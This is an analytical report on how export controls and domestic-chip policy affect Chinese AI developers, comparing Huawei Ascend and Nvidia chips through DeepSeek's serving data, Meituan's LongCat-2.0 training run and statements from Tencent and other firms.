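Seven weeks before the Financial Times report, The Information had explained R2's delay differently. According to SiliconANGLE's *DeepSeek's newest model delayed by GPU export restrictions* (2025), The Information's two anonymous sources said that DeepSeek had too few Nvidia chips to improve R2 and that Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder and chief executive, wasn't satisfied with the model. TechNode (2025) attributes the shortage to US restrictions on the H20, which also made it harder for other companies to run R1.

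TechNode adds that DeepSeek had used 50,000 Nvidia chips, 30,000 of them H20s, to train R1. That number looks more like the total number of chips the company had. The 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for V3, the model underlying R1, amount to only 56 hours on 50,000 chips.

Liang's dissatisfaction suggests that R2 had problems unrelated to Huawei. If he was judging a trained version of the model in June, DeepSeek must have trained it on Nvidia chips, because it had never completed a run on Ascends. One problem may have been poor training data. TrendForce, citing the Chinese outlet Mydrivers, reported that R2 needed far more data than R1 and that the data available in China was of relatively low quality. In 2026 Liang told investors that about half of DeepSeek's most important researchers were labelling data, which gives this account some support.

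DeepSeek's attempt to train on Ascend chips took place between late January and mid-August 2025, so it delayed DeepSeek by at most seven months, or four if the pressure began only after the H20 cutoff. The actual delay was probably shorter, since DeepSeek could work on data and run experiments on its Nvidia chips at the same time. DeepSeek's next full generation, V4, came out in April 2026, eight months after the reported return to Nvidia. The failed runs may explain much of why R2 was three months late by August, but they are a poor explanation for the wait after that.

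Both governments contributed to the delay, Beijing by encouraging the attempt and Washington by making the H20 scarce, but there isn't enough evidence to estimate each one's share.

### The chips behind V4

After R2, DeepSeek began adapting its models to Chinese chips before those chips were available. Its V3.1 model, released in August 2025, used an 8-bit number format that DeepSeek said it had designed for the next generation of domestic chips. Huawei's 910C couldn't process 8-bit floating-point numbers natively. DeepSeek also gave Huawei a prerelease version of V4 several weeks early so that Huawei could optimise its software, and reportedly didn't give Nvidia or AMD early access.

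Large Chinese companies expected V4 to run well on Ascends. Before the launch, Liu reported in *DeepSeek's New AI Model Will Be a Victory for Huawei* that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent had ordered hundreds of thousands of Huawei's upcoming chips in preparation. DeepSeek released the model on 24 April 2026 in two sizes, V4-Pro with 1.6 trillion parameters and V4-Flash with 284 billion. Zhang (2026) reported in *DeepSeek-V4 Officially Released and Open-Sourced* that both could run on Huawei's Ascend 950 systems and its older A3 systems.

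DeepSeek can run a model on Ascends without having trained it on them. An unnamed senior official in the Trump administration said that DeepSeek had trained V4 in China on Nvidia's most advanced chips, despite US export controls. If that is right, the chips were probably smuggled Blackwells. The US government enforces those controls and had an interest in presenting DeepSeek as a violator, so the claim needs independent support. Evidence from DeepSeek's own software slightly supports it. By December 2026 the company had published test results from a group of 64 B200s, so it had access to Blackwells somewhere, although it could have rented them abroad and used them only after V4's release.

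| Model and stage | Chips | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R2 training, 2025 | Ascends at first, then Nvidia | Three anonymous sources |
| V4 pretraining, the main training stage | Nvidia's most advanced chips | One anonymous US official |
| V4 post-training, which refines the model's behaviour | Unknown | The official's claim doesn't separate the stages |
| V4 serving at launch | Mainly Nvidia, with support for Ascends | Secondary reports |
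| V4.1 Flash serving, December 2026 | Ascend 950DT, and probably Nvidia's B200 | DeepSeek's operating data |

### What DeepSeek has said about its shortage of compute

Scarce compute seems to have limited V4-Pro's service and kept its price up. besthub.dev's *DeepSeek V4 Unleashed* reports that a new batch of Ascend 950 systems in the second half of the year would let DeepSeek lower the price and serve more users. The site is minor and the article gives the year as 2024 instead of 2026, so it is weak evidence on its own.

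Liang described the shortage more directly in meetings with investors, according to extracts from a leaked record published in July 2026 by 界面新闻, a Chinese business publication (*DeepSeek融资会议实录*, 2026). He said that DeepSeek would train larger models if it had the compute, and that Chinese developers were still far from the limits Silicon Valley companies were discussing. He also said that the lack of compute meant researchers ran fewer experiments and so gained less experience.

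Liang said that DeepSeek first set prices high because it feared too much demand, then cut them to a quarter of that level. DeepSeek seems to have been protecting limited capacity, but Liang also said that doubling the price would hardly reduce the number of tokens customers used. If so, the high price raised revenue but did little to ration compute.

TechNews 科技新報's *DeepSeek 創辦人梁文鋒放話華為一年就可擺脫輝達，美中差距只在算力* (2026) reports that Liang said DeepSeek's compute could support only models with around ten billion parameters. V4-Pro has 160 times as many, so the remark makes sense only if Liang meant the parameters a model uses for each token, which are a small part of the total in a mixture-of-experts model.

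Neither account separates the compute DeepSeek lost to US controls from what it lost to Beijing's preferences. In the SemiAnalysis report *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) say simply that DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs". They think this is why it works so closely with Huawei, which has chips but no leading AI lab of its own to show what they can do.

### Why serving moves more easily than training

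Chip failures disrupt training more than serving. In a large training run, thousands of chips work on the same update to the model, exchanging results at every step and waiting for the slowest chip. When one fails, the run usually stops and restarts from the last saved copy. Suppose a chip fails once every five years on average. A cluster of 10,000 would have a failure about every four hours, while a group of 128, the size of the Ascend systems DeepSeek uses for serving, would have one about every two weeks. If the chips failed three times as often, the training cluster would stop about every hour and a half, but the serving group would still run for almost five days between failures. A failure in one serving group also interrupts only the conversations that group is handling.

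Serving a model also needs less software than training it. During training, a chip has to calculate how each weight should change as well as the model's output, and small numerical errors can build up over weeks. A finished model's weights stay fixed, so engineers can concentrate on the operations that produce its output and compare the results with those from Nvidia chips.

Inference also lets a developer use different chips for different stages. One group of chips, such as 950PRs, can handle prefill and then send the cache of intermediate results to another group, such as 950DTs, for decode. DeepSeek's published figures are for 950DTs running both stages, so they don't show how well the two chips work together.

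Mixture-of-experts models help with the remaining weakness, memory bandwidth. 钛媒体's *硬件差 5.7 倍，实测只差 2.7 倍*, a contributor's article on a Chinese technology site, describes how DeepSeek spreads a model over many chips. In its decode tests, 64 chips share 384 experts, so each chip holds six experts, compared with 48 if there were only eight chips. A larger group also serves more users, and each expert receives tokens from all of them. With the same number of users per chip, each expert in a 64-chip group processes eight times as many tokens as in an eight-chip group every time a chip reads that expert's weights, so the chip does more arithmetic per byte read.

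DeepSeek measured higher throughput with 64 chips than with eight at every load it tested. It also warns in its documentation that once memory bandwidth stops being the bottleneck, spreading the experts across more chips only adds communication. In prefill, each expert already receives plenty of tokens, so DeepSeek uses groups of two to eight chips.

DeepSeek has also written its own software to send tokens between experts on different Ascend chips. The software reaches 90% to 95% of the links' physical limit in groups of eight to 32 chips, according to 赵 (2026) in *DeepSeek揭秘！昇腾每卡每小时挣118元*, a *21st Century Business Herald* article. This solves a software problem but does not make the links faster.

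### R1 on the CloudMatrix 384

Huawei had already shown in 2025 that Ascends could serve DeepSeek's models reasonably well. It ran R1 on the CloudMatrix 384, its system of linked 910Cs, after converting the model to 8-bit integers, which the 910C does support. The table shows the results for each chip. Huawei compared its results with published ones for Nvidia's H100 and H800.

| Test | Tokens per second | Tokens per second per TFLOP/s | Most the Nvidia chips could have delivered |
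| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prefill | 6,688 | 4.45 | about 8,800 |
| Decode, under 50 ms per token | 1,943 | 1.29 | about 2,550 |
| Decode, under 15 ms per token | 538 | 0.36 | – |

The last column is based on Huawei's finding that the 910C processed more tokens per unit of peak arithmetic than the Nvidia chips in both prefill and the slower decode test. Both Nvidia chips have a peak of about 1,979 TFLOP/s, so at the 910C's prefill rate of 4.45 tokens per second per TFLOP/s they would process about 8,800 tokens per second, but their published results were lower. By this calculation, a 910C delivered at least 76% of the throughput of an H100 or H800, more than the 60% DeepSeek's engineers had found for the same chip.

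Huawei tested its own system and had reason to tune it more carefully than other developers had tuned theirs. Dividing throughput by peak compute also favours the 910C in decode, because the chip has almost the same memory bandwidth as the H100 but a quarter less peak compute. If two systems were equally efficient and limited by memory, they would produce about the same number of tokens, but the 910C would score about a third higher.

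The results also depend on how fast users want their answers. At 50 milliseconds per token, each user gets 20 tokens per second and a chip can serve about 97 users at once. At 15 milliseconds, each user gets 67 tokens per second, but the chip can serve only about eight users, so its total output falls by 72%. Throughput figures for two chips are therefore comparable only if users get similar speeds on both.

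### DeepInfer and the results of December 2026

DeepSeek has since developed its own serving software for Ascends. On 30 September 2026 it released Ascend versions of six programming tools, including software for matrix multiplication, attention and communication between chips. Three weeks later it published DeepInfer, the system behind its commercial service, as TechNode's *DeepSeek open-sources inference framework with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips* (2026) reported. On 1 December it added the code it uses to serve V4.1 Flash on Ascend 950s.

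DeepInfer is a single system that schedules users' requests and manages the chips' memory. It prepares the next batch of requests while the chips process the current one, which reduces idle time. It can also produce output in fixed formats that other programs can read, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026).

DeepSeek published two hours of operating data with the code. The table combines its figures for Ascend with its figures for an unnamed rival chip, as listed in *Nyílt forráskódú lett a DeepSeek DeepInfer kódja* (2026) on HardverFokusz.hu, a small Hungarian hardware site.

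| V4.1 Flash in service | Ascend 950DT | Rival chip | Ascend compared with rival |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prefill, new tokens per second per chip | 26,030 | 77,740 | 33% |
| Decode, tokens per second per chip | 7,409 | 17,840 | 42% |
| Median wait for the first token | 277 ms | 205 ms | 35% longer |
| Revenue per chip per hour at off-peak prices | 117.9 yuan | 318.1 yuan | 37% |

赵 suspects that the rival is Nvidia's B200 or the GB200, a system with the same type of chip. DeepInfer supports only that generation of Nvidia chips. The ratios are similar in DeepSeek's attention software, where the Ascend 950 reaches 31% of the B200's speed in prefill and 36% in decode.

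Caching explains much of the short wait. Users sent an average of 98,440 input tokens per request, but 97.2% of these were already in the cache from earlier requests, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾推理代码* (2026). The chips processed only about 2,800 new tokens per request. DeepSeek's prefill rate of 929,600 tokens per second per chip includes the cached tokens and is 36 times the rate for new ones. The rate would be far lower for a service whose users mostly send new text.

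### Comparing the chips at equal speed

DeepSeek also published charts of decode throughput on the Ascend and the B200 under identical test conditions. 钛媒体 read the values off the charts, so they are approximate. A stream is one conversation that the chip is processing.

| Streams per chip | Ascend, tokens per second | B200, tokens per second | Ascend's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 2,700 | 2,900 | 93% |
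| 16 | 4,700 | 5,600 | 84% |
| 32 | 6,800 | 10,500 | 65% |
| 64 | 8,400 | 17,900 | 47% |
| 128 | 9,150 | 23,800 | 38% |
| 256 | 9,900 | 27,600 | 36% |

Chinese coverage has emphasised the top of this table. For example, 中财网's *DeepSeek昇腾推理规模化落地 国产AI算力商业化提速* (2026) reports that the Ascend reaches 94% of the rival chip's speed for a single stream under light load. 钛媒体 objects that no large service could afford to run at such a light load, and concludes that the gap between the chips depends on how many people use them.

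The 93% figure reflects a light load on both chips. Comparing them at equal speed per user gives a steadier result. Interpolating between the readings, the Ascend delivers roughly 30% as many total tokens per second as the B200, whether the Ascend is serving eight streams or 64. With eight streams, the Ascend produces about 340 tokens per second for each. The B200 nearly matches that speed with 32 streams, so its total output is almost four times as high. With 64 streams, the Ascend's speed falls to about 130 tokens per second each, while the B200 can serve 128 streams at about 185.

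DeepSeek's live figure of 42% may therefore be too favourable to the Ascend. At 138 tokens per second per stream, a total of 7,409 tokens per second means each Ascend served about 54 streams. On the charts, the B200 reaches the rival chip's total when each stream runs at about 280 tokens per second. If live conditions were similar, users on the rival chip got answers about twice as fast.

### How much Nvidia compute the 950DT can replace

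Even at 30% of the B200's performance, the Ascend 950DT did better than its arithmetic rate implies. Its 8-bit rate is 22% of the B200's by Epoch AI's figure, or 18% by 钛媒体's. In prefill, it delivered 33% of the B200's performance in live service and about 37% in the chart tests, even though arithmetic is often the limit there. 钛媒体 argues that DeepSeek tuned prefill for short waits and little communication, which left part of the B200's arithmetic capacity idle. In decode, the Ascend did somewhat worse than its memory bandwidth, which is half the B200's, would suggest.

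H100-equivalents therefore understate what the 950DT can replace in this kind of work. Measured that way, the 320,000 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026 equal about 70,000 B200s. If each 950DT does 30% to 42% of the serving work of a B200, they could replace 95,000 to 135,000 B200s. This second estimate applies to one model and one unusually skilled developer. Liang told investors that companies such as Alibaba and Tencent have costs several times higher than DeepSeek's because they lack its optimisations.

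The new release could help them catch up. 钛媒体 reports that the public code is at most 5% slower overall than DeepSeek's internal version. But *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (Chu, 2026) reports that it supports V4.1 Flash and provides only offline inference, not a complete online service. Developers with other models would have to adapt it. Software can also improve quickly after a release on any hardware. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) reported a hundredfold improvement in V4's serving performance within 26 days.

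The revenue figures are harder to generalise, because two busy hours probably aren't typical of a whole year. At 117.9 yuan (about $17.60) per hour, a 950DT would earn back Epoch AI's assumed price of $20,000 in 47 days of continuous work, but that excludes the cost of the rest of the system, electricity and staff. Liang told investors that DeepSeek aims to recover the cost of its equipment in ten months. The Ascend would earn more per yuan invested than the B200 only if a complete Ascend system cost less than 37% as much per chip as a B200 system.

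Liang has put Huawei's technology about two years behind Nvidia's, according to HardverFokusz.hu. The gap between individual chips is larger for serving V4.1 Flash. Nvidia's B200 dates from late 2024, and two years later Huawei's newest chip does less than half as much work.

Training is still a harder test of Huawei's chips than serving. 赵 cites several reports that DeepSeek will train its next model on the next generation of Ascends, and Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2027 or 2028. DeepSeek now has much better Ascend software than it had for R2, including faster communication between chips. But its results so far come from serving models on groups of 128 chips or fewer, which is little evidence of whether thousands of Ascends can work together for weeks without frequent failures.

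## Meituan's LongCat-2.0 and other models trained on Chinese chips

Meituan, a Chinese company best known for food delivery, has trained a 1.6-trillion-parameter model, LongCat-2.0, from scratch on domestic chips. It released the model on 30 June 2026, less than a year after the reports that DeepSeek had failed to train R2 on Ascend chips. Training used about 50,000 chips for more than a month, and about 10,000 Nvidia H100s could have done the same work in the same time. LongCat-2.0 is the strongest evidence so far that Chinese developers can train large models without Nvidia, provided they have several times as many chips and engineers who know how to use them.

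Two weeks before the release, Shen (2026, *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?*) knew of no top Chinese model that had been pretrained (put through the main stage of training) on domestic chips. Most models that had used them for training were smaller or more specialised, such as GLM-Image and BitCPM-CANN.

### The training run

According to Meituan's *LongCat-2.0* model card, the model has a mixture-of-experts architecture and uses about 48 billion of its parameters for each token. Meituan trained it on more than 35 trillion tokens over "millions of accelerator-days". The launch statement, as reported by 杨 (2026) in *训练全程由国产芯片完成，美团万亿级参数大模型 LongCat-2.0 发布*, gives a lower figure, over 30 trillion tokens, and a steady rate of more than 1 trillion a day.

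At 1 trillion tokens a day, training on 35 trillion would take 35 days. The run probably took a little longer, because this estimate doesn't allow for interruptions. Tabbit's *LongCat-2.0 Official Technical Blog* (2026), a browser company's summary of Meituan's own account, says the run took more than a month. With 50,000 chips, 40 days would be two million accelerator-days, the smallest number that fits "millions".

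Meituan reports no rollbacks, which presumably means it never had to return to a much earlier copy of the model because training had gone wrong. Chips must still have failed often. If each chip failed once every five years on average, a cluster of 50,000 would have a failure about every 53 minutes, or about a thousand during the run. Meituan cut its average daily failure rate by more than 70%, but it gave neither the starting nor the final rate, so outsiders can't compare its cluster's reliability with an Nvidia cluster's.

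### Who made the chips

Meituan hasn't named its supplier, referring only to domestic chips and "AI ASIC superpods" (an ASIC is a chip designed for one kind of work). But Shen (2026), in *Meituan debuts China’s biggest AI model trained on local chips*, noted that the company said it used HCCL, Huawei's software for communication between chips.

Outsiders have inferred that the chips were Huawei's Ascend 910Cs. xyzlabs's *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs* lists two of their clues, the speed of the network cards and the 64 GB of memory on each die. Another clue, from Tabbit's summary, is that Meituan's machines formed groups of up to 48. With eight chips each, 48 machines would have 384 chips, the same number as Huawei's CloudMatrix 384. Together with HCCL, these clues make the 910C very likely.

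Reports that several chipmakers were involved may have caused some of the confusion. China Economic Review's *China’s Meituan open-sources AI model built on Chinese chips* (2026) mentions that Huawei, Moore Threads and MetaX all confirmed that their hardware supports LongCat-2.0. This means that their chips can run the finished model, but it doesn't show which chips were used to train it.

The number of chips is also unclear. In April, unnamed insiders put it at 50,000 to 60,000 "cards", according to GMT8 Press. Engineers who work with Ascends often count each of a 910C's two logic dies as a separate chip. For example, *HyperParallel-FSDP* (2026), a paper on training software for Huawei's A3 system, uses a peak of about 353 TFLOP/s per chip, less than half the 910C's 752. Meituan's 50,000 could therefore be 50,000 910Cs or only 25,000.

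### How many H100s could have done it

Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token. Processing a token takes one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations. For LongCat-2.0, this gives:

arithmetic = 6 × 48 billion parameters × 35 trillion tokens ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations

With 30 trillion tokens, it would be 8.6 × 10²⁴. Either way, training LongCat-2.0 took roughly three times as much arithmetic as training Meituan's previous large model. *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) reports that the earlier model used 27 billion parameters per token and trained on over 20 trillion tokens in 30 days.

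At 1 trillion tokens a day, the LongCat-2.0 cluster delivered about 3.3 million TFLOP/s. An H100's 16-bit peak is 989 TFLOP/s, so the number of H100s needed to match the cluster depends on what fraction of that peak they reach.

| Utilisation of the H100s during the job | TFLOP/s per H100 | H100s needed | Domestic cards per H100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 198 | 16,900 | 3.0 |
| 33% | 326 | 10,200 | 4.9 |
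| 40% | 396 | 8,400 | 5.9 |

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the 40% as a common target for training. The 33% comes from DeepSeek's V3, which uses 37 billion parameters per token and took 2.8 million H800 chip-hours to train on 14.8 trillion tokens. DeepSeek's figure is the better guide because V3 is also a large mixture-of-experts model.

Meituan needed 50,000 domestic cards to train LongCat-2.0. A Chinese company that received 10,000 H200s in 2026 could have repeated the run in about the same time, because an H200 does arithmetic as fast as an H100. Even a small allocation of Nvidia chips is therefore valuable to a company that trains its own models.

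### Utilisation on Ascend and Nvidia clusters

Engineers usually measure the utilisation of a training job as model FLOPs utilisation (MFU):

MFU = (tokens per second × operations per token) ÷ (number of chips × peak rate)

The LongCat-2.0 launch statement gives only a 1.5-fold improvement in model FLOP utilisation (MFU). xyzlabs, summarising a Chinese article, puts MFU at over 30%, which is hard to reconcile with the token rate. At that rate, the cluster delivered about 67 TFLOP/s per card, or 9% of a 910C's peak and 18% of a single die's. At 30% MFU, 50,000 910Cs would have processed 3.4 trillion tokens a day and finished training in about ten days.

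Huawei's own results help explain the difference. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), by its Pangu team, reports an MFU of 30.0% in training a 718-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on about 6,000 Ascends. Before tuning the system, the team had reached 18.9% on 4,000 chips. After tuning, the larger cluster processed 1.46 million tokens per second, or about 243 per chip. The chips were apparently 910Bs, which have roughly the same peak rate as one 910C die.

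Pangu Ultra MoE uses about 39 billion parameters per token. The six-operations formula then gives only 57 TFLOP/s per chip, or about 15% of peak. Huawei must have counted about twice as many operations per token as the formula does, perhaps by including attention, the step that relates each token to earlier ones.

Meituan's cards each processed about 231 tokens per second, almost the same as Huawei's, with a somewhat larger model. Using Huawei's method, that would be an MFU of about 35% if each card is one die, but under 18% if each is a whole 910C. The reported MFU of over 30% therefore makes sense if Meituan counted dies, so the cluster probably had about 25,000 910Cs.

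MFU figures for Nvidia chips also depend on what is counted. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an MFU of 21% on B300s in steady operation and 18% when the slow periods after restarts are included. It uses the six-operations formula and leaves out the core of the attention calculation, which would have added about 2%. The table uses the same method for the runs.

| Training run | Chip | Reported MFU | Tokens per second per chip | TFLOP/s per chip by the formula |
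| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pangu Ultra MoE | Ascend 910B | 30% | 243 | 57 |
| LongCat-2.0 | probably one 910C die | over 30% | 231 | 67 |
| DeepSeek V3 | Nvidia H800 | – | 1,470 | 326 |
| Beam | Nvidia B300 | 21% | – | 472 |

Each of Beam's B300s did about seven times as much work as one of Meituan's cards, even though reported MFU was higher on the Ascend clusters, because the B300's peak is so high that 21% of it is still far more compute. MFU measures how well engineers use the chips they have, so it doesn't measure how much compute they lose by using weaker ones.

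The fairest comparison is between Pangu Ultra MoE and DeepSeek V3. Both are mixture-of-experts models with similar numbers of active parameters, and comparing their pretraining speeds in tokens per second avoids differences in how developers count operations. An H800 processed about six times as many tokens per second as a 910B, which suggests about three times as many as a two-die 910C. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in 8-bit, which the 910C doesn't natively support. This makes the comparison less useful for judging Huawei's engineers, but developers who forgo Nvidia chips do lose the advantage of 8-bit arithmetic.

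Dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, are easier to train efficiently. *Pangu Ultra* (2025) reports an MFU of over 50% when training a dense model with 135 billion parameters on 8,192 Ascends. That is above the usual 40% target, and shows that Ascend clusters can run simple, regular work about as efficiently as Nvidia clusters. But it is weak evidence of how efficiently they can train the mixture-of-experts models that Chinese developers now prefer, because those models have to send tokens between chips and can overload some experts while others sit idle.

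Training Pangu Ultra on 13.2 trillion tokens took about 1.07 × 10²⁵ operations, slightly more than LongCat-2.0 took a year later. At 50% utilisation, Huawei's 8,192 chips would have needed around 80 days if each had the peak rate of a 910C die. Meituan used six times as many cards but performed only about twice as many operations per second. Its achievement was keeping a much larger cluster working together on a more difficult kind of model.

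### What moving from CUDA to CANN involves

Most developers write their models in PyTorch, a programming framework that works with many kinds of chip. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026), a field study of Ascends, describes how a Huawei add-on matches each PyTorch operation to a kernel, a small program that runs on the chip. A model written for Nvidia chips may therefore run on Ascends without a complete rewrite, but it can run very slowly.

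*SLAI T-Rex* (2026), by a team at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, shows how much training speed on 910Cs depends on software. The team post-trained DeepSeek's V4-Pro on these chips, adjusting the finished model for problems such as scheduling and transport planning. With publicly available training recipes, the team reached an MFU of 11.67%. After extensively changing the software, it reached 34.22%, so the same chips did almost three times as much work in the same time.

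Many of the problems were in the kernels. Huawei had already tuned ordinary matrix multiplication well, so it kept the relevant part of the chip over 85% busy. But V4-Pro uses a new kind of attention that reads only selected parts of the text. One kernel for training this attention took 17% of all computing time, and the chip's arithmetic units were active for less than a tenth of that. The rest was spent moving data and working out which pieces to fetch.

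PyTorch also broke some of the model's newer steps into long chains of generic operations. One training step started 206,503 kernels, many of which only copied data or converted its number format. The engineers combined these chains into single kernels that keep intermediate results on the chip. An Ascend kernel needs one program on the chip and another on the host computer to schedule it, and the programmer has to control in detail how data moves. Engineers and AI coding tools also have far fewer examples to learn from for Ascend than for CUDA.

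Memory was another constraint. Each die has 64 GB, so the team at first had to split individual layers of the model across about four dies, which had to keep exchanging partial results. Communication took up 52% of the chips' working time. Sending tokens to experts caused only about 15% of this communication time, because Huawei's links within the system are fast. Most of it came from combining partial results and passing data from one group of layers to the next. The engineers reduced this traffic by splitting the attention layers across only two dies and moving some data to the host computer's memory.

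Numerical behaviour also has to match. Chips round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. In a cluster of thousands of chips, engineers can't easily tell whether a small discrepancy comes from harmless rounding, a faulty chip or a mistake in a kernel. Meituan wrote kernels that always produce the same result from the same input and checked that repeated calculations matched bit for bit, so any mismatch pointed to a real fault. The company also raised the precision of some important calculations and looked for memory errors that flip individual bits.

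Finally, the cluster has to keep running when hardware fails. According to Tabbit, Meituan's software detects broken links, routes traffic around them and tests repaired ones under heavy load before reusing them. According to the launch statement, the job can also continue with fewer or more cards as hardware fails and returns. Meituan also raised training speed by about 30% with Huawei-style groups of closely connected machines.

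Developers can avoid some of this work by designing a model for the chip from the start. Huawei's Pangu team simulated about 10,000 possible designs before choosing one. In its simulations, a version with 61 layers trained nearly 15% faster than an otherwise identical one with 66. The team also chose dimensions that divide evenly into the 16-by-16 blocks that Ascend chips multiply. A developer that brings over an existing model has much less freedom to make these choices.

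### The one-off cost and the lasting loss

A researcher told the South China Morning Post in August 2026 that switching to Chinese chips takes at least 50% more time and expense. In 2025, an executive described about three months of disruption. Both estimates may be right, because they seem to measure different things. The three months are a one-off delay, which would take up a quarter of the first year but only a twelfth of the first three years. If the extra 50% applies to every model, a developer can train only two-thirds as many models with the same budget, however long ago it switched.

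Three months is too short to move training at the largest scale to domestic chips. 王 reports in *美团开源万亿参数大模型 LongCat-2.0，五万卡国产算力全流程训练* that Meituan began adapting its work to domestic chips in 2023, about three years before it released LongCat-2.0. Meituan surely spent some of that time waiting for better chips and training other models. Still, a company that starts now would probably not match Meituan within a few months, even with published software to learn from.

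Much of the engineering also has to be repeated. Developers can reuse fault recovery and communication software from one model to the next, but a new architecture needs new kernels. V4-Pro at first ran at a third of its eventual speed because nobody had yet tuned some of its steps for Ascends. The field study found a similar problem in inference, where the Ascend version of a popular serving program is a separate codebase with only some of the CUDA version's features.

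AI tools may reduce this recurring cost. The T-Rex team built an agent that rewrites Ascend kernels, tests them and keeps the changes that help. It made the main attention kernels 9% to 24% faster and sped up a simpler operation almost twelvefold. *ForgeTrain* (2026) uses AI to develop complete training frameworks, including versions for Ascends. The models in its Ascend examples have only 130 million and 1 billion parameters, so it hasn't shown that AI can do the same for a model like LongCat-2.0, where much of the difficulty is coordinating thousands of chips.

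Better software can't make up for the chip's lower peak rate. The table compares what a whole 910C delivers with the 326 TFLOP/s that DeepSeek got from an H800.

| Evidence | TFLOP/s per 910C | Share of an H800 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pangu Ultra MoE, with two 910Bs counted as one 910C | 114 | 35% |
| LongCat-2.0, if its cards are single dies | 133 | 41% |
| T-Rex, with its MFU taken at face value | 257 | 79% |
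| A 910C at its full peak compared with an H800 at its full peak | 752 | 76% |

The T-Rex result is probably too favourable. It comes from post-training, and the team may have counted more operations per token than the formula does, as Huawei seems to have done. If LongCat-2.0 is the better guide to large pretraining runs, a 910C does about 40% of the work of an H800, so a developer needs about 2.5 of them to replace each H800. The 60% relative performance that DeepSeek's engineers found for the 910C would suggest a smaller loss.

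Only part of this loss will last. The 910C's peak is 76% of the H800's, so it would be about a quarter slower even with equally good software. The rest of the gap comes from utilisation, which developers can still improve, and from DeepSeek's use of 8-bit arithmetic. Huawei's 950 series also supports 8-bit, so that advantage may shrink once developers learn to train on the newer chips.

### How LongCat-2.0 compares with other models

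LongCat-2.0 is capable, but it wasn't the best model available when Meituan released it. The table shows some scores from its model card. Higher scores are better.

| Benchmark | LongCat-2.0 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Pro (software engineering) | 59.5 | 54.2 | 58.6 | 69.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 70.8 | 70.7 | 73.8 | 78.9 |
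| BrowseComp (finding information online) | 79.9 | 85.9 | 84.4 | 84.3 |
| GPQA-diamond (advanced science questions) | 88.9 | 94.3 | 93.6 | 92.4 |

LongCat-2.0 beat Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on six of the card's ten benchmarks, including three by less than half a point. It beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on three of the ten and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on two of the nine for which the card gives both scores. Many of the rivals' scores come from their own developers, who may have tested under different conditions, so the narrow wins are weak evidence that LongCat-2.0 is better.

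A preview of the model, under the name Owl Alpha, became one of the three most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. xyzlabs treats this usage as better evidence than benchmarks because OpenRouter customers pay for what they use, but Tabbit describes the preview as free, which would explain much of its popularity.

These rankings don't measure how much Meituan lost by using domestic chips, because a model's quality also depends on its data, its design and its developers' skill. The closest thing to a controlled comparison would be with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which has the same total number of parameters and almost the same number of active ones, and was reportedly pretrained on Nvidia chips, but Meituan's card doesn't include it. xyzlabs reports that some developers consider LongCat-2.0 slightly better at coding than GLM-5.1, another Chinese model, and worse than GLM-5.2. So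 training on domestic chips didn't keep Meituan from competing with other Chinese developers, though Meituan may have needed more money and time.

### How many companies could repeat it

Huawei had made about 610,000 910Cs by the end of 2025, enough for 12 clusters like Meituan's if Meituan used 50,000 of the chips, or 24 if it used 25,000. Far fewer companies could build such a cluster, because Huawei sold the chips to many customers, who need a large share of them to serve models to users. A training cluster needs tens of thousands of chips in one place, with fast links between them.

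Such a cluster will soon be harder to build from new 910Cs, since Huawei is running out of the foreign memory they use. A cluster of 950DTs would need about 38,000 to 75,000 chips to have the same arithmetic rate on paper. All the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026 would be enough for only four to eight such clusters, and DeepSeek and others also want those chips for serving models. Alibaba plans to train on chips of its own design, but it needs some of the same scarce memory.

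The largest Chinese technology companies could probably assemble a cluster like Meituan's if they made it a priority. Smaller developers would have to rent one. They would also need engineers who have worked with Ascends at this scale, and few companies have any. Gary Ng, an economist at the bank Natixis, told Shen that Chinese labs relying on domestic suppliers might develop more slowly and less efficiently than American ones.

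## What Tencent, Alibaba and MiniMax say about their compute

In November and December 2026, three Chinese developers described how scarce compute was affecting them. Tencent said its next model would take longer to train, and Alibaba lowered its forecast for cloud growth. MiniMax, a smaller AI company, said limited compute had held back its new model. All three also said they could serve users efficiently on Chinese chips. Their statements suggest that the shortage is mostly in training, although each company had reasons to frame its position as it did.

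### Tencent's next model

Tencent held its earnings call on 18 November, two days after the US government published its rule on remote access to chips. Martin Lau, Tencent's president, called the restrictions "unfortunate" and said they set everyone in China back (Ganglani, *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips*, 2026). He expected the next version of Hunyuan, Tencent's main model, to take longer to train.

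Lau didn't say how much longer. *小微日活3000万* (卫夕指北, 2026), a commentary on the call, dates the previews of the last two generations, Hy3 and Hy4, to late April and 28 August. At that pace, a Hy5 preview would have come out around the end of December.

James Mitchell, Tencent's chief strategy officer, says the company is also withdrawing from some compute contracts that it had already paid for. The rule gives existing suppliers until mid-February 2027 to obtain licences, so either Tencent is giving up compute earlier than it has to, or the contracts were for capacity that wasn't yet running.

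Mitchell expected no such problem for Tencent's cloud business, because it mostly runs inference. He said it could run small, efficient models such as Hy4 Flash on a "surprisingly limited number" of domestic chips. Hy4 Flash costs 95% less to use than the full Hy4.

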